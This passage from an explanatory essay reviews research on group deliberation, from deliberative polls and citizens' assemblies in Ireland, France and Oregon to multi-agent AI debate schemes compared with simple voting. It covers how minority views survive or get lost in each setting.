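The results for single policies are more encouraging. People at the same table shifted together on policies such as defence cuts, and their left–right outlook did not explain these shifts. This was equally true of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants who found the discussion informative tended to move against their own side, with liberals moving towards spending cuts and conservatives towards taxing the rich. However, people may call a discussion informative because it changed their mind, so this doesn't prove that information persuaded them.

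### Who changes places with whom

Averages and spreads can hide how much individuals change their minds. Suppose four residents of the invented town rate the basic income at 1, 3, 7 and 9 out of 10. After a discussion, their ratings, in the same order, might be 3, 4, 6 and 7. Everyone has moved halfway to the average of 5, and the strongest opponent is still the most opposed. Or their ratings might be 6, 3, 7 and 4, in which case the strongest opponent now mildly supports the plan and the strongest supporter has turned against it. The average, spread, homogenization and polarization are the same in both cases.

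In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) call this reshuffling "opinion mixing" and measure it with Kendall's τ, a statistic that compares two rankings. For every pair of people, they check whether the one who was more favourable before the discussion is still more favourable afterwards. τ is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped, so a lower value means more mixing. In the first version of the town's discussion, no pairs swap and τ is 1. In the second, three of the six pairs swap and τ is 0.

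They applied this to two large online polls run in collaboration with Meta. The 2022 poll, on bullying and safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants. Each poll also had a control group, and opinions mixed more among the participants than among the controls on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023.

The effect is consistent but small. In 2022 the median τ was 0.248 with discussion and 0.296 without, so about 38% of pairs swapped places with discussion and 35% without. In 2023 the figures were about 34% and 31%. Most of the reshuffling therefore had nothing to do with the discussion. A lower τ also doesn't show that people had good reasons for changing places, because it would fall too if they had answered the second survey more carelessly.

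The control groups also help show whether discussion homogenizes opinions. Their members' opinions converged on nearly every question without any discussion, apparently because they had answered the same survey twice. In the 2022 poll, participants' opinions spread further apart on 39% of the questions. Variance on the median question fell by 4.0% among participants, compared with 6.8% among the controls.

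This makes the slight homogenization in the 21 polls look even less like an effect of discussion, because Luskin and colleagues measured each group's change without subtracting a control group's change. For a group with a standard deviation of 0.3, a 6.8% fall in variance is a homogenization of about 0.01, close to the 0.013 they found.

A third poll, in 2021, involved 617 participants from 38 US colleges and universities, and its proposals included a grant of $1,000 a month for every adult. For this poll, Goyal and colleagues could also link opinions to what people said. Language models rated 6,232 statements for support, novelty and justification.

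Groups tended to move in the direction their discussion favoured, and moved more when speakers justified their positions. New arguments made no detectable difference. The pattern also held for people who had said nothing about the proposal, so it can't simply reflect speakers announcing changes they had already made. However, the poll had no control group, and a statement counted as justified if it included examples or anecdotes, so a moving but unrepresentative story would qualify.

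### What would count as an improvement?

Some questions, such as whether to introduce a basic income, have no answer key. For these, Luskin and colleagues propose a standard that works in principle, the "full-consideration" attitude. This is the view a person would hold, given her own values and interests, if she had unlimited information and time to reflect. A discussion improves her judgement if it brings her closer to that view. Nobody can observe that view, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs.

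Knowledge is the easiest of these to check because factual questions have right answers, and there is good evidence that discussion improves it. Fishkin and colleagues report that participants in America in One Room gained knowledge over the weekend. Ten months later, they were also more likely than the control group to know which party controlled each house of Congress. The event had not covered this, and their scores on it had not risen by the end of the weekend, so they seem to have learned it on their own afterwards.

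More people also have an opinion after discussion. In the 2022 poll that Goyal and colleagues studied, "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants, but only from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls. These figures don't measure whether the new opinions were good.

The evidence that people weigh reasons is weaker. The link between justification and opinion change suggests that they do, as do the shifts by liberals and conservatives against their own side on the deficit. Both findings are correlations, and neither shows that the better argument persuaded people. Organisers can ensure that participants hear opposing arguments, but a survey of opinions before and after cannot show how each person judged those arguments.

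Consistency with a person's own values is harder still to assess. The closest evidence is that in 2020, America in One Room participants voted more in line with their own policy views than the control group did. Fishkin and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation helps people to vote for what they want. However, they do not check whether the participants' votes already matched their views more closely before the event, and the participants were better educated from the start. Policy views are also only a rough guide to values, since a person can favour a policy because she is mistaken about what it would do.

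Without such a standard, we can't tell from the surveys whether the opinions that faded after America in One Room were better than the ones that replaced them. A Republican who went home more sympathetic to refugees, but whose sympathy had faded by the following summer, may have reached a better-informed view in Dallas and lost it during a bitter election campaign. Or she may have been swayed by pleasant company and then gone back to what she really thought.

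## How do groups of people lose minority views, and how do citizens' assemblies keep them?

If the wheelchair user in the invented town drops her objection to the basic income, the group's average view hardly moves, but its answer may no longer mention the $300 a month she would lose. She might drop it because everyone else seems to agree. She might never think to mention something that only she knows. Or she might speak, but nobody takes up her point. Psychologists and political scientists have studied all three problems, mostly in small groups of strangers.

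### Going along with a visible majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed students a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. People who judged alone almost always answered correctly. In the group sessions, each real participant sat among several people secretly working for Asch and heard most of them answer first. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the people working for Asch all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them in about a third of those rounds, although roughly a quarter of the participants never did.

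When one other person gave the right answer, participants' errors fell to about a quarter of their earlier level. Errors also fell sharply when that person instead chose a line further off than the majority's. In another version, participants heard the majority but wrote their own answers down privately, and they conformed much less. Much of the effect therefore came from reluctance to disagree aloud, which is a good reason for a secret ballot. That reluctance doesn't explain everything about real discussions, since the Colorado groups shifted in their anonymous answers too.

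Appointing someone to disagree seems to help a group less than sincere dissent does. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups that included a devil's advocate, someone assigned to disagree. The sincere dissenter prompted the others to come up with more solutions, and more original ones. The devil's advocate tended to make people think of further arguments for what they already believed. In a related experiment, sincere dissent worked better than three versions of the devil's advocate role, including one in which the group knew that the advocate really held the assigned view.

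One plausible reason is that people can discount an objection when they know somebody was told to make it. Nemeth measured how dissent affected the majority's thinking, not whether the minority's point survived in the group's decision, so a devil's advocate could still help get an objection written down. An AI agent given a persona with instructions to object is more like a devil's advocate than a sincere dissenter.

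### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also overlook something important when nobody disagrees. Suppose three residents must recommend either the old mill or the station for a day centre, and the five facts below matter equally.

| Fact | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| The station is in the town centre | All three |
| The station has a low rent | All three |
| The mill has a step-free entrance | Wheelchair user |
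| The mill has a new roof | Man near retirement |
| The mill is on the late bus route | Warehouse worker |

Each resident knows two points in favour of the station and one in favour of the mill, so all three would vote for the station. But together they know three points for the mill and two for the station. They would find that the mill is the better option only by sharing the point that each of them alone knows.

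In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. They wrote the profiles so that one candidate was the best. When every member received all the information, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. When the researchers divided the candidate's good points among the members, fewer than a quarter did, even though each group still had the complete profile between them.

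Part of the reason is probability. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, then a fact known to k people comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.4, a fact that all three residents know has a 78% chance of coming up, and a fact that only one of them knows has a 40% chance. The chance that all three facts about the mill come up is 0.4³, or about 6%.

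Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of this kind in 2012 and found that groups whose information was scattered among members were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the information. These were mostly short laboratory tasks with a correct answer. A citizens' assembly has weeks, and its organisers can give everyone the relevant facts that they or their experts know. Somebody has to ask the members for the rest, such as what only the wheelchair user knows about the mill's entrance.

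Even then, the group may ignore what she tells them. *Political Deliberation*, a research review by Myers and Mendelberg (2013), describes one test of equality as whether a piece of information has the same influence no matter who introduces it.

### Who speaks, and who counts

A group's decision rule can affect who speaks. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) formed 94 groups of five people at two sites in the United States. They randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group decided by majority vote or had to be unanimous. Before doing a task for money, each group had to agree on the "most just" way to share the earnings, for instance by letting everyone keep their own, guaranteeing a minimum or dividing everything equally. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average, without a moderator,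 and voted by secret ballot.

The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track and measured speaking time. In a group of five, an equal share is 20%. The table shows the average share for each man and each woman in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
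| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke far less than the men in her group, and the gap closed only when women outnumbered men four to one. Under unanimity, one or two women spoke nearly as much as the men, but a lone man among four women took up almost 29% of the conversation, up from an equal share under majority rule. The researchers attribute this to the need for everyone's consent, which makes the group hear everyone and so helps whichever sex is in the minority.

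Influence followed a similar pattern. Afterwards, each participant privately named the most influential member of the group. In groups where women were the minority, a woman got the most votes or tied for the most 25% of the time under unanimity and 13% under majority rule. Where women were the majority, the figures were 53% and 73%. No woman who was the only woman in a majority-rule group ever came top. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, a follow-up by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, found that women who were few in number under majority rule faced a negative balance of interruptions when they spoke, and then lost influence in their own eyes as well as other people's.

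Each combination of rule and number of women had only six to ten groups, so the individual percentages are rough. All the participants were white. The influence scores measure who seemed influential, not whose preferred rule won. The researchers did check whether women spoke less because they had different views about sharing money or because someone else had already made their point, and neither explained the gap.

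Requiring unanimity can help a minority be heard, but it can also put pressure on the minority to agree, which speaking time doesn't measure. A group that needs everyone's consent must listen to its last objector, but it also has reason to wear her down. Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may pressure minorities to go along in the end. It could therefore get the wheelchair user's objection a better hearing and also make it less likely to appear in the result.

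Moderated discussions seem to be more equal. Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, analysed five American deliberative polls, four of them online, with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in speaking time, word count or number of statements. In the poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes, compared with 13 for white participants.

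Like Luskin and colleagues in their 21 polls, Siu found that groups did not consistently move towards the opinions of their more privileged members, although in one poll 71.4% of the groups moved towards the university graduates' view. People who spoke more did not pull the others towards their views.

These results don't contradict the experiment, because the conditions were different. In the online polls, people queued to speak, moderators could mute a speaker or reorder the queue, and nobody had to reach a joint decision. Siu, who helps run such polls at Stanford, had no unmoderated groups for comparison, so the results may be due to the moderators or to the lack of a group decision. A citizens' assembly usually has moderators too, but it must make joint recommendations, so it has to choose a decision rule.

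### Ireland: counting the dissenters

Since 1983, an article of Ireland's constitution had protected "the right to life of the unborn", with due regard to the mother's equal right to life (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). In 2016 the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, asked an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, whether to change it. Laffoy described the process in a statement to a parliamentary committee (Oireachtas, 2017). A polling company chose the members at random within quotas for age, sex, class and region. Over five weekends they heard from 25 experts, 17 campaigning and representative groups, and six women whom the article had affected.

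Random selection depends on the people who carry it out. A random check by the assembly's own staff found that seven new members who considered how Ireland holds referendums in January 2018 had joined without going through the agreed procedure. The final report of the Citizens' Assembly (2018) states that the majority view on four questions could no longer be determined.

The members voted on abortion in April 2017, and the transcript published by the Citizens' Assembly (2017) shows how they settled the ballot wording. They had suggested issues the month before. Laffoy, her staff and legal advisers then spent perhaps 15 hours on a draft, which the members received before Easter. They held four ballots, each depending on the result of the one before. Before each vote, the members could question the lawyers and propose changes. They voted in booths, a retired election official oversaw the count,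 and Laffoy read out the results as both numbers and percentages.

| Question | Majority | Minority | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the article in full? | No: 79 | Yes: 12 | Not offered |
| Delete it, or replace or amend it? | Replace or amend: 50 | Delete: 39 | 2 |
| Leave abortion law to parliament, or limit parliament through the constitution? | Parliament: 51 | Constitution: 38 | 3 |
| Allow abortion without restriction as to reasons? | Yes, with or without a time limit: 52 | Never: 29 | 6 |

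The last row is one of 13 grounds for abortion that the members voted on separately, up from eight in the draft. The "no opinion" option was there mainly for the 12 who had wanted to keep the article. Without it, they would have had to choose between two ways of getting rid of an article they supported, or spoil their vote. The official percentages leave out "no opinion" answers, so the 52 votes count as 64%, although they were 60% of all valid votes.

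The secret ballots protected people from the kind of pressure Asch studied, but they could not settle who decided what was on the ballot paper. Before the second vote, Laffoy explained that the legal consequences of simply deleting the article were uncertain, and referred to a barrister's paper. Afterwards a member complained on behalf of 13 people that this had received too much emphasis, with no alternative opinion. Six people switching sides would have reversed the result. Other members were angry at the suggestion that they had been misled, and at what they saw as lobbying. Laffoy reviewed her notes, found nothing misleading and refused to rerun the vote. One member said through a facilitator that they were now so confused they didn't know "how to get there".

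A dispute then arose over the third ballot. One member wanted the first option simply to authorise parliament to legislate on the termination of pregnancy, without mentioning any rights of the unborn. Laffoy would not put this to a vote. There was a reasonable case against the change, since the two options would then have differed in substance as well as in who had the power to decide. The members instead voted by show of hands between the original draft and a version that added the rights of the pregnant woman, and the second version won.

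In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters backed the change, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026). The new text provides only that the law may regulate the termination of pregnancy, and mentions no rights of the unborn. Voters adopted wording very close in substance to what Laffoy had kept off the ballot.

The assembly recorded the size of each minority precisely but recorded much less of its reasoning. Laffoy assured the dissenters that their votes and voices would have a place in the report. The report's appendix prints members' written comments word for word. But in the form members filled in, *Member Reflective Exercise* (2017), the Citizens' Assembly asked for suggestions on further recommendations, not for the reasons for their votes. A politician trying to learn why 12 members wanted to keep the article would have to piece their reasons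 together from the comments, the transcripts and the campaign groups' papers.

Opponents of abortion also disputed the process as a whole. The Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" that had given up "even the pretence of balance", according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. Laffoy had deliberately begun with expert evidence instead of giving the two sides equal time, and didn't balance the campaigners until the fourth weekend. Only 13% of the members voted to keep the article, while about a third of voters opposed the change a year later. The gap could be due to what the members had learned, chance in a small sample or a slant in the programme, and the vote counts aren't enough to separate these explanations.

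### France: writing the disagreement into the report

France's citizens' convention on the end of life put more of the minority's case into its main text. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an official advisory body, ran it from December 2022 to April 2023. It recruited about 185 people by calling random telephone numbers and matched them to the population by sex, age, region, type of area, education and occupation. The prime minister asked them whether the rules on care for the dying suited the situations people face or needed to change. They met for 27 days over nine long weekends, worked in small groups and full sessions, and wrote their own proposals.

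The final report records that about 76% of those voting supported some form of assisted suicide or euthanasia, under conditions, and it sets out the arguments on both sides. Opponents argued, among other things, that many patients and doctors still did not know or use the options in the existing law, which allows deep sedation until death in some cases. They also argued that a new right could put vulnerable people under pressure. The report includes disagreements among the supporters too, for example over whether patients should have to take the lethal substance themselves. Nearly everyone supported better palliative care.

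When the members voted on the report as a whole, 92% approved it. If roughly the same people took part in both votes, at least two-thirds of those who had not supported assisted dying approved a report that recommended it. They could do this without giving up their position, because the report included that position too. This is very different from six residents all signing a statement that basic income "offers real opportunities and also raises challenges".

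### Oregon: a page for each side

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review goes further and does not require its panels to make a recommendation. Since 2010, panels of 20 to 24 voters have spent four or five days studying a statewide ballot measure. They question supporters, opponents and experts, then write a short statement of the most important facts and the arguments for and against. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it mails to every voter.

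This format protects the losing side of the panel very well, because the opposing case gets its own heading however few members hold it. It works less well for members whose view is neither yes nor no. The wheelchair user would support the basic income if the supplement stayed, but if her view were listed under "arguments against", she might look like one more opponent of higher taxes.

### Does the search for consensus hide conflict?

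Some political theorists think better procedures won't solve the problem, because the ideal of deliberation is itself at fault. In 1997 Lynn Sanders argued that participation is not equal if some kinds of people routinely speak more than others, and that deliberation rewards those who already sound reasonable to the powerful. She preferred testimony, in which people tell their own story without having to present it as a case for the common good. Iris Marion Young similarly argued, in Siu's summary, that formal discussion favours men and the well educated because it values assertive speech over tentative speech, and abstract argument over stories and experience.

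These are partly claims about fact, and the evidence on them is mixed. The findings on women outnumbered under majority rule support Sanders. In Siu's deliberative polls, groups with more highly educated members offered fewer reasons for their opinions, which counts against the idea that less privileged people give fewer reasons. The Irish assembly made room for testimony by hearing from the six women. But measuring how long people speak and how many reasons they give doesn't show whether listeners gave a story as much weight as a legal opinion, and the second Irish ballot suggests that a legal opinion can matter a great deal.

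Chantal Mouffe's objection is more fundamental, and equal speaking time would not answer it. She argues that every consensus leaves something out and reflects who currently has power, so presenting it as the outcome of reason hides a continuing conflict. She would rather have opponents keep fighting for their positions while accepting each other's right to do so.

John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer replied to this kind of criticism in 2006 by changing what participants are supposed to agree on. Their answer, the meta-consensus that Flechtner proposes as a goal for AI agents, has three parts. People can recognise one another's values as legitimate, even if they rank them differently. They can accept that a disputed factual belief is credible enough to consider. And they can agree on which options to consider and how those options relate to one another. In the invented town, the shop owner could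 accept that a disabled resident's security matters, and the wheelchair user could accept that the tax might drive customers away, even if they still vote on opposite sides.

How people see the options affects whether a majority vote can settle on one. Suppose three residents rank three plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, so whichever plan wins, two residents would rather have a different one. This can't happen if everyone sees the options as lying along the same line and prefers those closer to their own favourite. The option favoured by the person in the middle then beats every other option in a head-to-head vote.

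In the Irish citizens' assembly, 81 members expressed a view on when abortion should be allowed without restriction as to reasons. Of these, 29 chose never, 25 chose up to 12 weeks of pregnancy, 23 chose up to 22 weeks and 4 chose no time limit. "Never" was the most popular single answer. But if members preferred the options nearest to their own, 12 weeks would have beaten "never" by 52 to 29 and beaten 22 weeks by 54 to 27. Ireland's 2018 law set the limit at 12 weeks. The members' votes pointed to a result even though they disagreed about abortion, and the record still shows the 29 votes for "never".

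Mouffe could still reply that somebody drew the line. A person who believes that abortion is the killing of a child does not see 12 weeks as a halfway point, and the Pro Life Campaign had rejected the process before parliament began to consider its results. Meta-consensus requires less of a minority than consensus does, but the minority must still accept a description of the dispute, which may be what they most want to contest. The member who tried to shorten the third Irish ballot was contesting such a description, and needed the right to put an amendment to the vote more than another turn to speak.

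## How do AI debate schemes work, and does debate add anything to a vote?

Like the organisers of a citizens' assembly, anyone who sets up a discussion among AI agents must choose who hears whom, in what order they speak and how the group decides. Most current schemes go back to two papers from 2023. In one, Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In the other, Tian Liang and colleagues had agents argue against each other in front of a judge. Both methods are called multi-agent debate, although the agents in the first don't have to take sides.

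The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing any other answer.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers, usually with their reasoning.
3. Each agent writes a new answer. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat for several rounds.
4. A rule turns the final answers into a single one.

A debate scheme can choose its final answer by a vote, in which the most common answer wins, or by the verdict of a judge, an additional agent that reads the discussion. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, one agent proposes an answer, a critic responds, both make speeches, and a judge reads the transcript. A scheme can also require consensus, in which case the agents keep talking until enough of them accept the same answer or they run out of rounds.

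### Who hears whom, and when

If all agents write at the same time, each sees only what the others wrote in the previous round. If they take turns, the first speaker has an advantage. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents speaking in turn often just polished the first agent's answer. Restricting communication improved accuracy on a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points when each of three agents had to draft its own answer first, and by 7.4 points when the agents could see one another's latest solutions but not discuss them.

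Designers can also limit which answers each agent reads. In a sparse debate, each agent reads only some of the others' answers, such as those of its two neighbours in a ring, so it has less text to process. In a centralized debate, one agent reads all the answers and writes an updated answer. A point made only by the wheelchair user's agent would then be lost unless the central agent kept it.

Some commercial products work similarly. xAI's *Multi Agent*, a documentation page updated in November 2026, describes a version of the Grok model in which 4 or 16 agents "discuss and collaborate" on a question and a leader agent writes the answer. By default, users see only the leader's answer and its use of tools such as web search. They can't tell whether any agent disagreed unless the leader mentions it.

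Microsoft announced two multi-model modes for its research assistant, Researcher, in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). In Critique, one model drafts a report and another reviews and improves it. In Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model write separate reports, and a judge model summarises where they agree and differ. Users also get both full reports, according to Microsoft's help page, so they can check the summary against them. Council isn't a debate, because the two models never answer each other.

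*The Star Chamber*, a code-review tool from Mozilla.ai, similarly collects feedback from several companies' models and shows where they agree and disagree. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think explores several hypotheses in parallel (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*). This is closer to the first step of a debate than to a discussion.

### Debate against a plain vote

A debate that ends in a vote may do well only because it has several agents. To test this, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the result after debate with a simple vote on the agents' first answers. They used five copies of a small model and seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table shows average accuracy. For each kind of debate, it gives the best result from two, three or five rounds.

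| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Debate, all agents see one another | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, each agent sees some others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote beat every kind of debate on average, and debate through a central agent did worse than a single agent. Longer discussions didn't help. When all the Qwen agents saw one another's responses, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

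For Qwen, though, the vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate variant scored 76%. Without that test, the two are level at about 73%. For Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead without arithmetic. In the test closest to a question of values, the models chose which of two responses was more helpful and less harmful. Neither small model scored above 54% with any method, which is barely better than guessing, so we can't tell from that test which method handles values better.

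Choi and colleagues repeated parts of the comparison with larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best debate variant scored within half a point of each other on both tests. With three GPT-4 agents on four tests, the vote was ahead on two, level on one and slightly behind on the other. They also gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different personas, such as a doctor and a mathematician. The vote still scored higher on school mathematics (93.7% to 89.0%), but debate scored higher on medicine (84.2% to 82.4%). They did not mix different models, so this tested only mixed roles.

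Some of the earlier enthusiasm for debate may have come from a measurement error. Researchers use a program to extract each agent's final answer from its text, and the program can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. On school mathematics, debate beat the vote 75% to 67% with an extraction method from earlier work. When Choi and colleagues made every agent give its final answer in a fixed format, the vote won 94% to 89%.

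A newer study, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), found slightly better results for debate. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds. Debate beat the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 for another. The researchers left out questions with numerical answers, where Choi and colleagues had found the vote furthest ahead, and this may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

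As a control, Batra and colleagues also had the agents reconsider their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. All three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often when they debated than when they reconsidered alone. On questions where they had initially disagreed, three agents that debated for twelve rounds counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, by the same kind of calculation that Hossain and colleagues used for AI judges. Three agents that reconsidered alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10. Debate can therefore make the group's answer slightly more accurate, but it also makes unanimity much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

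*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports the most lopsided result. Five models from different companies each answered 270 questions, and the study compared several ways of choosing among their answers. In the simplest, GPT-4o read all five answers and picked one. In the most elaborate, separate agents defended the answers through opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments before GPT-4o chose. The simplest method had a win rate of 82.5%, compared with 13.8% for the debate, even though the debate used about two and a half times as much text.

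This is weaker evidence against debate than it looks. GPT-4o both chose the simple method's answer and judged which method had won, which gave that method an advantage. A different judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts only 68% of the time. The other two "deliberation" methods involved no discussion, since a weaker model just ranked or scored the drafts. Kaushal and Singh also did not include a vote. Their experiment mainly suggests that having other agents argue first may not improve a capable model's choice of the best draft.

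### Why belief stays the same on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why discussion adds so little. In their model, each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and it gives the answer with that probability. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

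Suppose five agents are choosing between A and B, and each starts with a weight of 3 for A and 2 for B. Each agent's belief in A is 3/5, or 0.6, so on average three of the five will answer A. After hearing all five answers, each agent's expected belief in A is (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), which is still 0.6.

In a single round, four As raise the belief in A to 0.7 and two lower it to 0.5. The belief rises, stays the same or falls about a third of the time each. The changes cancel out on average, whatever the starting weights. If the total weight is S, the belief in A is p and there are n answers, the expected new belief is (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p.

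Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which may go up or down but stays the same on average. If chance takes the agents to 0.7, their expected belief after the next round is still 0.7, not 0.6. Nothing in the process pulls them back to where they started or towards the truth. Later answers also count for less because they join a larger total. Chance events in the first rounds therefore have a lasting effect.

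Voting does improve on 0.6. If A is correct, five independent answers give A a majority 68% of the time. If the agents debate for one round and then vote, this falls to 67%, because the same first-round answers now influence every vote. The theorem is only about average belief, so it doesn't prove that debate can never beat a vote.

The result depends on two main assumptions. One is that agents start with equal beliefs and all see one another, or more generally that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears. This can fail in a sparse debate. If three agents are connected in a line and only one at the end answers A, the middle agent hears that answer but the agent at the far end doesn't, so their beliefs diverge.

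The other assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a careful proof and a wild guess each add 1. Real agents don't quite do this. When Batra and colleagues separated the two parts of a message in tests on Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning moved the reader's preference about twice as much as the bare answer. But bad reasoning can persuade too, so paying attention to reasons doesn't guarantee that agents move towards the truth.

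To check the model, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and described it as essentially flat. It was flat on most of the tests, but on formal logic the Qwen agents fell from 49% to 40%. The model is a useful baseline, though real discussions can also make answers systematically worse.

### When the starting mix is wrong

Under this model, discussion cannot correct an unrepresentative starting mix of views. Suppose the invented town is evenly split on the basic income, but the language model is biased towards it, so each agent starts with a belief of 0.6 in favour. However long the agents talk, their average belief over many discussions stays at 0.6.

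A vote makes this worse. Five agents would produce a majority for the plan 68% of the time, and 101 agents would do so about 98% of the time. This amplification can help on factual questions, as Condorcet's jury theorem describes, but on questions of values it turns a slight lean in the language model into an almost certain result. Evidence that voting beats debate on factual tests therefore doesn't justify polling agents to settle contested questions.

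Giving the agents different personas doesn't remove the problem. Choi and colleagues show that when unlike agents all see one another and have the same total weight, their individual beliefs can move but the group's average belief is still a martingale. For example, three agents might support the plan with a belief of 0.9 and three oppose it with a belief of 0.1, each with a total weight of 10. After one round, the supporters' expected belief is 0.75 and the opponents' is 0.25. The average is still 0.5, but the gap between the two sides has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.5. In the terms of Luskin and colleagues, the group has homogenized without polarizing, even though no agent gave a reason.

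If the designer had chosen four supporters and two opponents instead, the average would have started at 0.63 and stayed there. Deliberative polls deal with this by drawing a random sample of the public. With AI agents, the designer has to get the mix right before the discussion starts. Even that may not be enough, because real agents can also drift towards a position of their own.

### Diversity and confidence

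Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, accept the martingale result and try to get round it with two ideas from research on human groups. One is to start with more varied answers. They generate ten answers to each question and choose five with as many distinct answers as possible. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was correct from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama3.1-8B.

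Replacing some repeated starting answers with rarer ones changes where the debate starts but not how agents update their beliefs afterwards. It can also weaken a correct majority. The proof that it helps assumes that groups with more distinct starting answers are at least as likely to end up right. In ordinary debates, the correlation between initial diversity and improvement was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

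The other idea is to have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10 and give more weight to confident answers. In the earlier example, suppose three agents answer A with a confidence of 8 and two answer B with a confidence of 4. If each answer counts in proportion to its confidence, A gains 2.4 and B gains 0.8, so belief in A rises from 0.6 to 5.4/8.2, or about 0.66. If the confidence scores were swapped, belief in A would fall to about 0.54. Weighting by confidence therefore helps only if agents tend to be more confident when they are right, and language models are often very confident in wrong answers.

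Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the agents, rewarding them for correct answers and for confidence that matched their accuracy. With both changes, debate beat a vote by an average of 1.7 percentage points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama across six tests. Ordinary debate lost to the vote with both models. Agents trained to combine answers without using confidence scores also did worse than those that used them, which suggests that the scores helped. But the vote came from untrained agents, so if training also improved the agents' first answers, the comparison overstates what debate adds.

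Of these ideas, only the more varied start carries over easily to contested questions. It could bring in the wheelchair user's position when five random answers would have missed it. Confidence is harder to use because the training requires an answer key, and the basic income question doesn't have one. Without an answer key, a confidence score would mostly give extra influence to whichever persona sounded most certain.

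### Voting or consensus

The rule for ending a debate can matter as much as the debate itself. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven rules in debates among three agents with expert personas, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Four were voting rules: casting one vote each, ranking the answers, approving any number of them, or dividing 25 points among them. The other three required more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents to agree.

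With the small model Llama 3 8B, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 percentage points on three reasoning tests, while consensus did better by 2.8 points on three knowledge tests. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that voting lets agents explore several lines of reasoning, while consensus makes them check one another's facts.

The large figure for reasoning is misleading. Voting beat consensus by 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and only 0.2 on multi-step questions. On the mysteries, the small model had trouble following its instructions under the consensus rules, and the gap disappeared with the larger Llama 3 70B. The differences on knowledge tests are about the same size as the variation between runs. The study is a good reason to test the decision rule for each task, but it only weakly supports a general recommendation to vote on reasoning tasks and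 seek consensus on knowledge tasks.

Consensus did have one clear advantage over voting, which was in recognising when a reading question had no answer in the text. Groups that had to be unanimous did this best. Every agent in such a group has to accept a false answer before the group gives it, whereas under a vote the answer only needs the most support.

A unanimity rule protects a minority view only if the agent representing it is willing to object. For people, such a rule can give a lone objector leverage, as it did for outnumbered women in the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues. AI agents seem to make less use of that leverage. Under the consensus rules, they agreed after an average of 1.4 rounds. Approval voting produced no decision in 59% of cases because the agents often approved every answer, which created a tie.

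## Why do AI agents agree so quickly?

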